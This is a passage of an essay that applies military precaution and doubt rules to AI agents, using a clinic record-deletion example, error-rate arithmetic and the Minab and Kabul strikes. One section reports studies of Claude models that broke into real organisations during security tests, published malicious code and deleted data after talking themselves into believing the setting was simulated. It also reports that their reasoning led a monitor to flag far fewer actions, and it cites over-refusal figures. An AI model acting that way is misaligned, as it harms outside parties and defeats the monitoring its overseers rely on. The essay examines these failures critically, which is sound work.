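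In a letter of 24 July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted the problem in 2019, but the note was in a software tool with no link to the target database, and the result of that check never reached the people choosing targets.

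AI's role is harder to establish. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and proposes targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

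In March, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the error on people. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis from the same month, pointed to outdated coding of the target and considered an AI error unlikely. But according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that an internal Pentagon inquiry had attributed the error to outdated intelligence, late updating of satellite images and too much trust in AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his own opinion about the final call, and the inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

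These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Software that ranks database entries will recommend outdated ones along with the rest, even when it works exactly as its makers intended. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That comparison does little to explain Minab, where the reported fault was an old record and nobody has reported that Maven misread an image.

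Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and recorded at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, also give a minimum of 157 dead, including 120 pupils and at least 26 members of staff. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. A local prosecutor counted 156. The highest figure comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN article of 16 July republished by Egypt Independent.

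Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians but had said that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Guard Corps base. In July, AP found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. With the inquiry unpublished, the public account of what went wrong depends largely on unnamed officials.

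The Belgrade and Minab strikes went wrong at different stages. In Belgrade the attackers hit a building they had not meant to hit. In Minab the missile apparently reached the location in the file, but the file was out of date. An agent can make either mistake. Suppose the clinic keeps a test copy of its database, and the manager tells the agent to practise there. If an old settings file lists the live database under the name "test", every deletion will remove a real patient's record, even if the agent compares the records correctly. Or the agent may open the right database but use a list of duplicates it drew up on Monday, two days before staff corrected the twin's misspelt first name.

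### One flagged record in three

A checker that looks very accurate can do a lot of damage, even with current data and the right database. Of the clinic's 10,000 records, 200 are duplicates and 9,800 should stay. If the agent's comparison flags 99% of the duplicates and wrongly flags only 1% of the other records, it flags 198 duplicates and 98 records that should stay. If the agent deletes all 296, about a third of the deletions destroy a patient's only record.

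The share of flagged records that are wrong is

wrong share = (f × S) / (f × S + t × D)

where S is the number of records that should stay, D is the number of duplicates, t is the fraction of duplicates that the checker flags and f is the fraction of distinct records that it flags by mistake. Here that is 98 / (98 + 198), or about 33%. Distinct records outnumber duplicates by 49 to one, so a small fraction of them is still a lot of records. If half of the 10,000 were duplicates, the same checker would flag 4,950 correctly and 50 wrongly, and only 1% of its deletions would be mistakes.

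The two error rates are easy to confuse. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets that a method wrongly classes as targets, which is 1% for the clinic's checker. In a later example, each person in a group has a 99% probability of being a target, and Wolf gives the group a false-positive rate of one in 100. This second rate is the share of flagged people who are not targets, which is 33% for the clinic's checker. A deployer who reads "1% false positives" in a product description should find out which rate the seller means.

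Wolf's first precaution is to measure the error rate, because nobody can judge what a further check is worth without knowing it. Before deleting anything, the clinic's staff could draw 60 flagged pairs at random and settle each one by telephone. With this checker they would expect to find about 20 mistakes, enough to stop the project immediately. If they found none, they could be roughly 95% confident that fewer than one flagged record in 20 was wrong, though that could still mean errors affecting a dozen patients.

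For only 1% of the flagged records to be wrong at the same detection rate, the checker could wrongly flag only about two of the 9,800 distinct records. It may be impossible to tune a single comparison that precisely. A second check is more promising if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the agent also looks up each patient's identity number, and this lookup clears 90% of the records flagged by mistake and wrongly clears 1% of the true duplicates. About ten of the 206 records still flagged would then be wrong, or 5%. A second model that uses the same surname, address and birth date may repeat the first model's mistakes and leave most of the 98 wrongly flagged records on the list.

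The agent can also use a stricter threshold for flagging duplicates, but it will then miss more of them. Wolf points out that this tradeoff is painful in war, where a stricter threshold lets real targets escape. In the clinic, a missed duplicate is a nuisance that someone can deal with later.

### Checks that run before the command does

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a low-overhead kind of check that software can run just before an agent's action takes effect. The main concern is silent failure, in which an action affects the wrong target without producing an error message. When a command produces an error, the agent can read the message and try again. After a silent failure, it continues as if the action had worked.

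In one experiment, a checker screened 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) covering 482 installed tools. A fifth were valid examples written by people, and Althoubi had altered the rest so that each contained an error, such as a nonexistent program or an option the program does not accept. The checker caught 95.8% of the faulty commands but rejected 10% of the valid ones.

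Checking only that the syntax was valid and the program existed caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the test of options, which relies on incomplete lists extracted from each tool's help text. Althoubi then had the checker give no verdict on the most ambiguous type of option. False alarms fell to 7%, and the checker caught as many errors as before. But none of the planted errors used that type of option, so the experiment could not show whether the change would make the checker miss more errors.

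As in the clinic example, the share of alarms that are false depends on how common faults are. Four in five of the test commands were faulty, presumably a much higher share than for a working agent. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were faulty, the improved checker would catch about 48 of them and flag about 67 valid ones, so most alarms would be false. Althoubi's proposed gate allows for this by blocking a command only when it fails one of the two exact tests. A suspicious option produces only a warning. This division is sensible for typing errors, which are usually easy to notice, but a warning is a poor safeguard against permanent deletion, as the notices that commanders bypassed before Minab suggest.

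A second experiment is closer to the problem of the Monday list. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 files of Python code and established the correct result of each edit in advance. The files then changed slightly before each edit was applied, as they might if a colleague were working on them. The outcome depended almost entirely on how the edit specified its target.

| How the edit specifies its target | What went wrong silently |
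|---|---|
| Line numbers | 99.1% of edits, after the file had shifted by one line |
| The name of a function | 12.7% of edits, even in files that had not changed |
| An exact quotation of the code to be replaced | None, if the software refused ambiguous matches |
| A passage that resembles the quotation | 2.3% of single edits, 39.3% of edits in several parts |

Line numbers fail when text has moved, because the edit overwrites whatever is now at that position. Function names fail when a file contains two functions with the same name. If an exact quotation doesn't match the current file, the edit stops with an error that the agent can see. The edit also needs to stop when the quotation matches more than one place. When Althoubi let the software take the first of several matches, silent errors rose from zero to 2%. A tool that required a long enough quotation and refused to edit whenever the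 match was uncertain made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

This is a reason for the clinic to avoid any delete tool that accepts only a row number. A safer tool would also require the name, birth date and last-edited time that the agent saw when it compared the files, and would refuse to delete the record if these no longer matched. The check takes almost no time. Althoubi's command checker took a median of 2.55 milliseconds once it had loaded each tool's options.

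The checker, though, judges only whether the action as written is valid and unambiguous, not whether the agent's plan is right, so a command can pass and still delete the wrong database. In Wolf's terms, this kind of check helps with identifying and locating the target, but not with the earlier stages. Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but isn't trying to get round the check. Because the faults and file changes were deliberate, the figures do not show how often agents make such errors in real use.

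### Does distinction require a low error rate?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) argues that the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons and what they direct them at, and that it does not set a general standard of reliability for the weapon itself. Wood therefore thinks critics of autonomous weapons misread the principle when they argue that using these weapons violates it because machines cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones.

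Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for tanks. "The mere possibility of mistargeting civilian objects" does not settle whether using it near such vehicles is lawful. It may be unlawful, but it may be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available and the danger to civilians does not outweigh the military gain.

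Wolf gives the error rate more weight. If a method produces an extremely high rate of false positives and the operators do not correct it, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack. Below that level, whoever uses the method must still take every feasible measure to lower the rate. Neither scholar gives a numerical threshold, and Wood also accepts that attackers must take precautions, so their views may differ little in practice.

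They differ more on what a predictable mistake is. Proportionality normally weighs harm to people who are near a lawful target. Wood's analysis also weighs harm to the driver of a bulldozer this way, even though the weapon has targeted the bulldozer itself by mistake. This is defensible, because a commander who fires at tanks isn't trying to kill the driver. But the same argument could excuse a lot. If a commander knows that one strike in three will hit a bulldozer, it becomes hard to argue that he is directing the attacks only at tanks, because at some point aiming at a class of things requires being able to distinguish them from others.

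If the reports are accurate, American conduct at Minab looks hard to defend on either view. Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried after the Second World War, under which a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. The rule protects a pilot who cannot see that a man on the ground is wounded, but holds an infantryman standing beside the man to a higher standard. At Minab, the United States already had the reported notices and the December images. The UN fact-finding mission alleged more than a failure to check. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes the mission's September report, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack".

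Wood's argument does little to help the deployer in the clinic case. The manager meant to target only duplicates, but 98 patients lost their records. The weighing that might excuse a mistaken strike requires a military advantage, which the clinic case lacks. The Rendulic rule applies better here. An agent that can open both files, query an identity register and ask the manager is closer to the infantryman than to the pilot, so its deployer can fairly be expected to make it use that access.

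The error rate also matters for a practical reason: the designer of a delete tool sets a rule for every run, whereas a commander decides on one attack at a time. Once somebody has measured the tool, the designer knows roughly how many records it will wrongly destroy. Whether or not the law of war requires a low error rate, a design norm for agents should set one, stated as a share of the actions taken.

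### A current source and a last look

The first norm is that an agent should confirm what it is about to affect against a source that is current and independent. A source is current if somebody has checked its information recently enough for the purpose, so each record needs a date of last confirmation as well as a date of entry. The delete tool can then refuse to delete any record whose last confirmation is older than a set limit. The agent should not be able to dismiss the refusal on its own, and a manager should have to override it record by record. Letting a manager clear every refusal with one click would recreate what CNN's sources describe.

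A second source is independent if it could have disagreed with the first. Two exports of one database will agree even if the original entry is wrong. According to Kaine's letter, publicly available data clearly showed a school at Minab. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that some targeting experts said an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag such anomalies for a person to review. At the clinic, an independent source might be the identity number held by a patient's insurer, or a note in the appointment system that two patients are sisters. The note helps only if somebody has connected the appointment system to the agent. The 2019 note on the school reportedly failed because there was no such connection.

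The other norm is to check at the moment of action. In the clinic, hours may pass between the comparison and the deletion while staff keep working. A database can compare the record with what the agent saw and delete it in one indivisible step, so nobody can change it in between. The tool should also confirm which database it has reached by reading an identifier from the server, because a mistaken agent would already be relying on a label in a settings file or its own notes. If the list has 200 entries, this check has to run 200 times.

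Neither norm can replace the other. The last look compares the record with what the agent expected to find, and the twin's record would pass because it is unchanged, in the right database and under the right number. Only outside evidence can show that it belongs to a different girl. But that evidence can't protect a patient whose record has moved into row 4,017 since the agent looked. For some pairs of records, the insurer will have no number and nobody will answer the telephone, so even after every check it can make, the agent won't know whether the records belong to one patient or two.

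## What doubt requires

An attacker can finish every feasible check and still not know who is in a building. Additional Protocol I has a default for such cases, called the doubt rule. Under Article 50(1), anyone whose civilian status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. If it is doubtful whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

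The presumption for objects does not cover a barracks or an ammunition store, because neither is normally civilian. The clinic's records are comparable to normally civilian objects, because most of them are the only record for their patient. The equivalent default is to treat two records as belonging to two people until something shows otherwise, so the agent would keep both.

Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. Attackers are almost never completely certain, so if the slightest doubt were enough, hardly any attack would be lawful. But the presumption would protect hardly anyone if it required overwhelming doubt.

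### How much doubt is enough

When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule for people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. France made a similar declaration about the safety of troops when it joined in 2001, but did not require the doubt to be substantial.

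The international tribunal on the Yugoslav wars used a different test in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. Because this was a criminal trial, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victims were combatants. A commander might take too few precautions and still not be guilty by that standard.

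The US Department of Defense long rejected the presumption of civilian status. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the Department argued in its 2015 Law of War Manual that a presumption might require more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilians.

In July 2023 the Department reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revised text, which the Lieber Institute quotes, calls this presumption "the starting point" for a commander's judgement in good faith. But the Department still permits attacks despite "some doubt", under conditions that, according to another Lieber Institute commentary, include deciding in good faith and taking feasible precautions to verify the target.

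Critics objected that the revision was too demanding. The legal scholars Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts argued that the Protocol's presumption applies only once doubt has arisen, whereas the American one requires soldiers to treat everything around them as civilian from the start. A further commentary from the Lieber Institute said the Department was imposing a practice that the Army's own field manual had called "more restrictive" than the law. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, considered the changes significant but confusing to implement. The strength of the presumption is hard to judge because the Department did not specify how much information displaces it. If any contrary indication is enough, the presumption adds little to the duty to verify.

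A manual also doesn't guarantee that forces will follow it. In *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses the Department of deliberately weakening the safeguards behind the rules since 2025, including by replacing the top lawyers of three services.

American policy has sometimes required more than the law does. For drone strikes outside areas of active hostilities, President Obama's 2013 policy required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians. President Trump relaxed the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty" in 2017, and President Biden restored "near certainty" in 2022. None of these policies expressed the required certainty as a percentage.

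### Fixed thresholds and their critics

Philosophers have argued about whether one level of confidence is right for every case. Adil Haque, in *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), argues that a soldier must have a minimum level of confidence before killing someone, however useful the killing would be, because killing a civilian is worse than failing to stop a combatant. How much confidence the soldier needs beyond that minimum depends on the balance of risks. Haque also expects soldiers to accept some danger to themselves to find out more.

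Seth Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* (2018) criticises fixed thresholds modelled on the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". A 95% threshold would forbid killing a man who is 94% likely to be about to murder a thousand people, just as it would if he were 94% likely to be about to break someone's arm. Lazar would weigh the possible wrongs by their probabilities, as decision theory does with good and bad outcomes, and give extra weight to the wrong of killing an innocent person.

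Fixed thresholds also cause trouble when an agent acts repeatedly. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that two acts can each pass a threshold while the pair fails it. If the clinic's agent makes 200 deletions and is 99.8% sure of each, the chance that all 200 are right is about 67%, assuming that errors are independent. Someone who would not accept a one-in-three risk of wrongly deleting at least one patient's record would approve each deletion on its own but reject the batch.

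Weighing expected harm avoids that contradiction, because the expected gains and losses of the separate deletions add up. But it also allows a large enough benefit to justify acting on very weak evidence, which Haque's minimum is meant to prevent. A designer could combine the two by weighing expected harm and also requiring a minimum strength of evidence that no benefit can lower.

### Delete, ask or leave the record alone

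Let p be the probability that a flagged record really is a duplicate, B the benefit of deleting it if so, and H the harm of deleting it if not. If leaving the record alone counts as zero, the expected value of deleting it is

p × B − (1 − p) × H

which is above zero only if

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose B is 1 and H is 500, so that losing one patient's record cancels the benefit of removing 500 duplicates. The threshold is then 500/501, or 99.8%. About a third of the checker's flags are wrong, so a flagged record has only about a 67% chance of being a duplicate. Deleting it has an expected value of about −165.

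These values are illustrative, and a patient might choose a much higher H than the manager would, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. If H were only 50, the threshold would still be 98%. At 67%, deletion is worthwhile only if losing a patient's record is at most about twice as bad as keeping a duplicate.

The agent can also ask the patient. Suppose a telephone call costs c and always settles whether the record is a duplicate, so that the agent deletes it only if it is one. The expected value is then p × B − c. Asking is better than leaving the record alone only if c is below 0.67, or two-thirds of the benefit of removing a duplicate. If the call costs more than that, the clinic should keep the possible duplicate.

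Asking can be right even above the 99.8% threshold. At 99.9%, deleting the record is better than leaving it, but deleting still has an expected loss of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5. Asking is better still if the loss from making the call is less than that. In general, asking is better than deleting if c is below (1 − p) × H.

Asking a question does not always settle the matter. If half the calls go unanswered and the agent leaves those records alone, a call is worth making only if it costs less than 0.33. Wrong answers are more dangerous than unanswered calls. Suppose the agent asks a receptionist who recognises every true duplicate but sometimes approves deleting a distinct record. If she does so for more than about 0.4% of the distinct records she sees, the clinic would do better to leave all the flagged records alone, even if her time were free.

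In war, holding back can get people killed, which is the concern behind the British and French declarations about the safety of troops. If inaction causes a loss L whether or not the target is the right one, the threshold for acting falls to (H − L) / (H + B). With L at 100 and the other values unchanged, it would be 80%. The clinic loses almost nothing by waiting, so it has little excuse for acting at a lower probability.

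This works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 998 in every 1,000 records rated 99.8% turn out to be duplicates. A model can write "99.8% certain" without having that record of accuracy. To be 95% confident that fewer than one rating in 500 was wrong, the clinic's staff would have to check about 1,500 such records and find no mistakes. The clinic has only 200 duplicates, so it could never establish this from its own database. It would be much easier to lower H, for instance by archiving records instead of deleting them.

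### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, presented the findings of the official review that November. Intelligence had led the strike team to expect an attack involving a white Corolla. The team followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and interpreted what it saw as preparation for a bombing. Said found no violation of the law of war and attributed the mistake to errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes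 before the launch, although Said stressed that this was easy to miss at the time.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. An observation should raise the probability that a driver is a bomber only to the extent that bombers are more likely than other drivers to produce it. White Corollas are common in Kabul, and an aid worker loads containers and visits several addresses on a normal day. Eight hours of such observations may provide very little evidence, even if they seem to provide a lot.

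The doubt rule could not protect Ahmadi if the people watching him no longer had any doubt. A precaution against this has to work earlier, while the team is still forming its belief. To reduce confirmation bias, Said recommended measures that included having someone present whose job is to question the team's conclusions. In the 2023 Manual, the US Department of Defense describes such practices as precautions the law doesn't require. The commentary from the Lieber Institute disagrees. If commanders know that bias leads to mistaken targets and that training or an appointed critic can reduce it, the duty to take feasible precautions surely includes those measures.

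### Claude models that took the internet for a simulation

Anthropic found a comparable problem in its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a closer analysis and a fourth case. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

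Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied the company's user data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an outside company's system but stopped when it recognised the company as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. The model later broke into a third party's machine.

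Mythos 5 considered that it might have reached the real internet. It wrote that publishing the code would then be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It decided that the environment was simulated partly because it did not recognise the issuers of the security certificates, which were genuine. It also took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them. When automated scanners installed its code, it treated them as scripted actors. The research model ran many tests of its surroundings. Some replies seemed too fast for the real internet, and it concluded that it was inside a complete replica.

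In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and described the models' belief that they were in a simulation as arguably reasonable. By September it had withdrawn that assessment, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. The evidence for the change came from a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each result the model had received, without the history of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run. For the research model's testing period, the figures were 66% and 31%. Both models could recognise the evidence, but they mostly failed to do so once they had a plan and an explanation that permitted it.

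Anthropic then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When it made the signs of a real system clearer just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the code, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish the code in 22% of those runs.

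In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. By the formula above, a 5% chance is too high if the harm would be more than 19 times the benefit. The benefit here was finishing a test exercise, so the model should have stopped on its first estimate instead of changing the estimate to fit its plan.

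The doubt that mattered for Opus 4.7 was about permission. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the test's organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Adding a record that showed a business several years old made no meaningful difference. The model acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice on the company's system denying access reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

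Asking the agent "Are you sure?" is therefore a weak check. It is better to ask "Who authorised this, and for which system?", because the answer must include something that another person can look up. The reviewer should also avoid relying on the agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

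To compare models, Anthropic built simulated tasks that no model could complete without breaking the rules. One was a security exercise that imitated the incidents, and the others involved ordinary software and data work.

| Model | Runs of the security exercise with a severely harmful action | Runs of the other tasks with an attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
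| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates in the security exercise are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the AI system running it tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models that did harm also correctly described the situation as fake in some way. But models learn mostly in simulated environments, where "this isn't real" is usually correct, and Anthropic suspects that this biases them towards assuming the same elsewhere. An agent's estimate of the probability that a situation is fake can be well calibrated in training and still be badly wrong when the agent works with real records.

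Anthropic was assessing its own products, but a British government body reached similar conclusions about a separate incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests, this time deliberately allowing internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

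*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. Evidently, it is easier to get these models to express doubt than to act on it.

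### Why agents guess

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that incentives encourage agents to proceed when they lack the information or permission to do so safely, and calls these incentives "compliance bias". Human raters prefer confident answers, so training rewards confidence. Many benchmarks also score only the final result. An agent that guesses a missing record number and happens to be right gets full marks, while one that checks first may run out of steps and get none. Some graders give zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

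One proposed alternative is "informed abstention", in which software pauses the agent before a tool call, identifies what is missing and suggests a way to get it. In this proposal, three gaps justify a pause.

- A specification gap means that the call lacks a required detail. The manager asks the agent to delete "the old Garcia record" when there are four, and the agent should ask which one.
- A verification gap means that the agent cannot confirm something on which the action depends, such as whether an earlier merge succeeded. It should make one limited check and hand the matter to a person if that fails.
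- An authority gap means that nobody has approved this particular high-impact action. The agent should prepare the action, explain exactly what will change and wait for approval.

The agent doesn't know whether the two records belong to one patient or to twins. This is a verification gap, and more authority won't close it. If the manager approves the deletion without learning anything about the patients, the agent has permission but is no more likely to be right about whether the records are duplicates.

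Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea on seven models in simulated personnel and server administration. In 120 scenarios something necessary was missing, and in 24 matched scenarios the user had supplied it. They compared agents with no special rule, agents with written instructions to pause, and agents behind a software gate. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or gate blocked the action, followed by the share of authorised tasks that the agent completed.

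| Model | No rule | Written instruction | Software gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

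The written instruction almost stopped three of the models from acting. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks without the instruction but only one with it, because the model kept requesting approval the user had already given. The gate did better on both measures for most models, though Llama completed fewer authorised tasks with the gate than without it. Part of the gate's advantage came from a separate model that read the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, and checked whether the user had authorised the action.

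The evidence is preliminary. All 144 scenarios are variations on 24 originals, and there are only 24 authorised tasks, so a single task changes the second figure by about four percentage points. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also describe excessive refusal as a form of compliance bias, which stretches the term. Opus 4.6 blocked most authorised tasks before anyone had told it to be careful, so incentives to proceed cannot explain all its errors. It also proceeded in more than a third of the hazardous scenarios, so it was poor at telling when caution was appropriate.

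Work on question answering suggests that better reasoning will not automatically fix this. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions that have no answer. The newest models did much better on Anthropic's September 2026 tests of whether agents hold back, except in the security exercise. But those tests measure whether an agent respects a boundary, which is easier to define than whether it should have asked about a twin.

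### What developers tell their models

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It asks Claude to look for quicker ways to handle uncertainty, such as posing a question while continuing other work, or making choices that people can reverse. It also asks Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

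OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, took a similar approach in its 2025 versions. When a request is unclear, the model should usually make a sensible guess and state its assumptions, but it should lean towards asking first if a wrong assumption would do too much harm. In both documents, as in the formula, the choice depends on how the burden of asking compares with the expected harm from a mistake, but neither document gives any numbers.

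The constitution also addresses what went wrong with Mythos 5. It urges Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. Anthropic published that advice months before it released Mythos 5, and uses the constitution in training. The advice was right, but the model still reasoned its way around it.

### An agent that always asks

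The calculation doesn't recommend asking about everything, which would make an agent useless. Suppose the burden of asking a question is 0.1, a tenth of the benefit of removing a duplicate. With H at 500, the agent should leave the record alone if the probability of a duplicate is below 10%, delete it without asking if the probability is above 99.98%, and ask in between. Now suppose the agent is reformatting telephone numbers and keeps the old versions, so H is only 0.5. If it is 90% sure of a change, the expected harm from a mistake is 0.05. That is half the burden of asking, so the agent should just make the change.

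The clinic can also spend less time on its questions. Calling about all 296 flagged records at five minutes each would take almost 25 hours, but an identity lookup could clear most of the mistaken flags before anyone makes a call. The agent can present the remaining pairs together, with the differences marked, while it continues with other work. Asking fewer and better questions also improves safety, because people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

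Sometimes the agent doesn't need to ask, only to be able to give up. If it has no acceptable way to leave a task unfinished, it has a reason to talk itself out of its doubts. Anthropic reran the research model's incident with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When the rerun started at the point where the model's original target disappeared, the model took this option within four turns every time. When it started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model did so within ten turns in only 40% of runs.

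The objection about usefulness has already influenced training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them that also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour, but it has not identified a single cause or measured the penalty's effect separately.

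The employees who compared the two versions could feel the burden of every needless question. The organisations that Mythos 5 later harmed took no part in that comparison, and the clinic's patients would take no part in a similar one. If developers judge an agent's questions only by how much they annoy the user, they will count c in full and leave out most of H.

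## How much care is feasible, and the choice of means

Calling every patient on the agent's list would settle most of the clinic's doubts, but it would take almost 25 hours. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything "feasible", but no more, to verify a target, and to take all "feasible" precautions when they choose how to attack it. What this standard would require of the clinic depends on how burdensome each check is, which is very different for an agent than for a soldier.

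### What "feasible" means

Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible". The usual definition, practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, comes from later treaties that the ICRC cites: the 1980 protocols on mines and on incendiary weapons, and the 1996 revision of the mines protocol. The United Kingdom and several other states used nearly the same words in declarations when they ratified Additional Protocol I. The 1996 revision also lists some of the circumstances that count, including a minefield's effect on local civilians over its whole life and whether the army could use something other than mines. A commander judging feasibility must therefore consider alternatives to the weapon he already prefers.

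The definition mentions humanitarian and military considerations without explaining how to weigh them. Wolf compares a precaution's humanitarian benefit, mainly the civilians it would save from death or injury, with its military burden. Checks can slow an operation, use up resources, expose troops to danger or let a real target escape. Most rules of war make no allowance for such burdens. For example, a state may not deliberately bomb homes, however burdensome it would be to spare them. The duty to verify does allow for them, because the drafters wrote "feasible" into it. On Wolf's reading, attackers must take a precaution if its benefit outweighs its burden. If the burden is too great, they may attack without the precaution, but only if the attack still satisfies distinction and proportionality. Wolf adds that this weighing need not use the same standard as proportionality, but doesn't propose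 another one.

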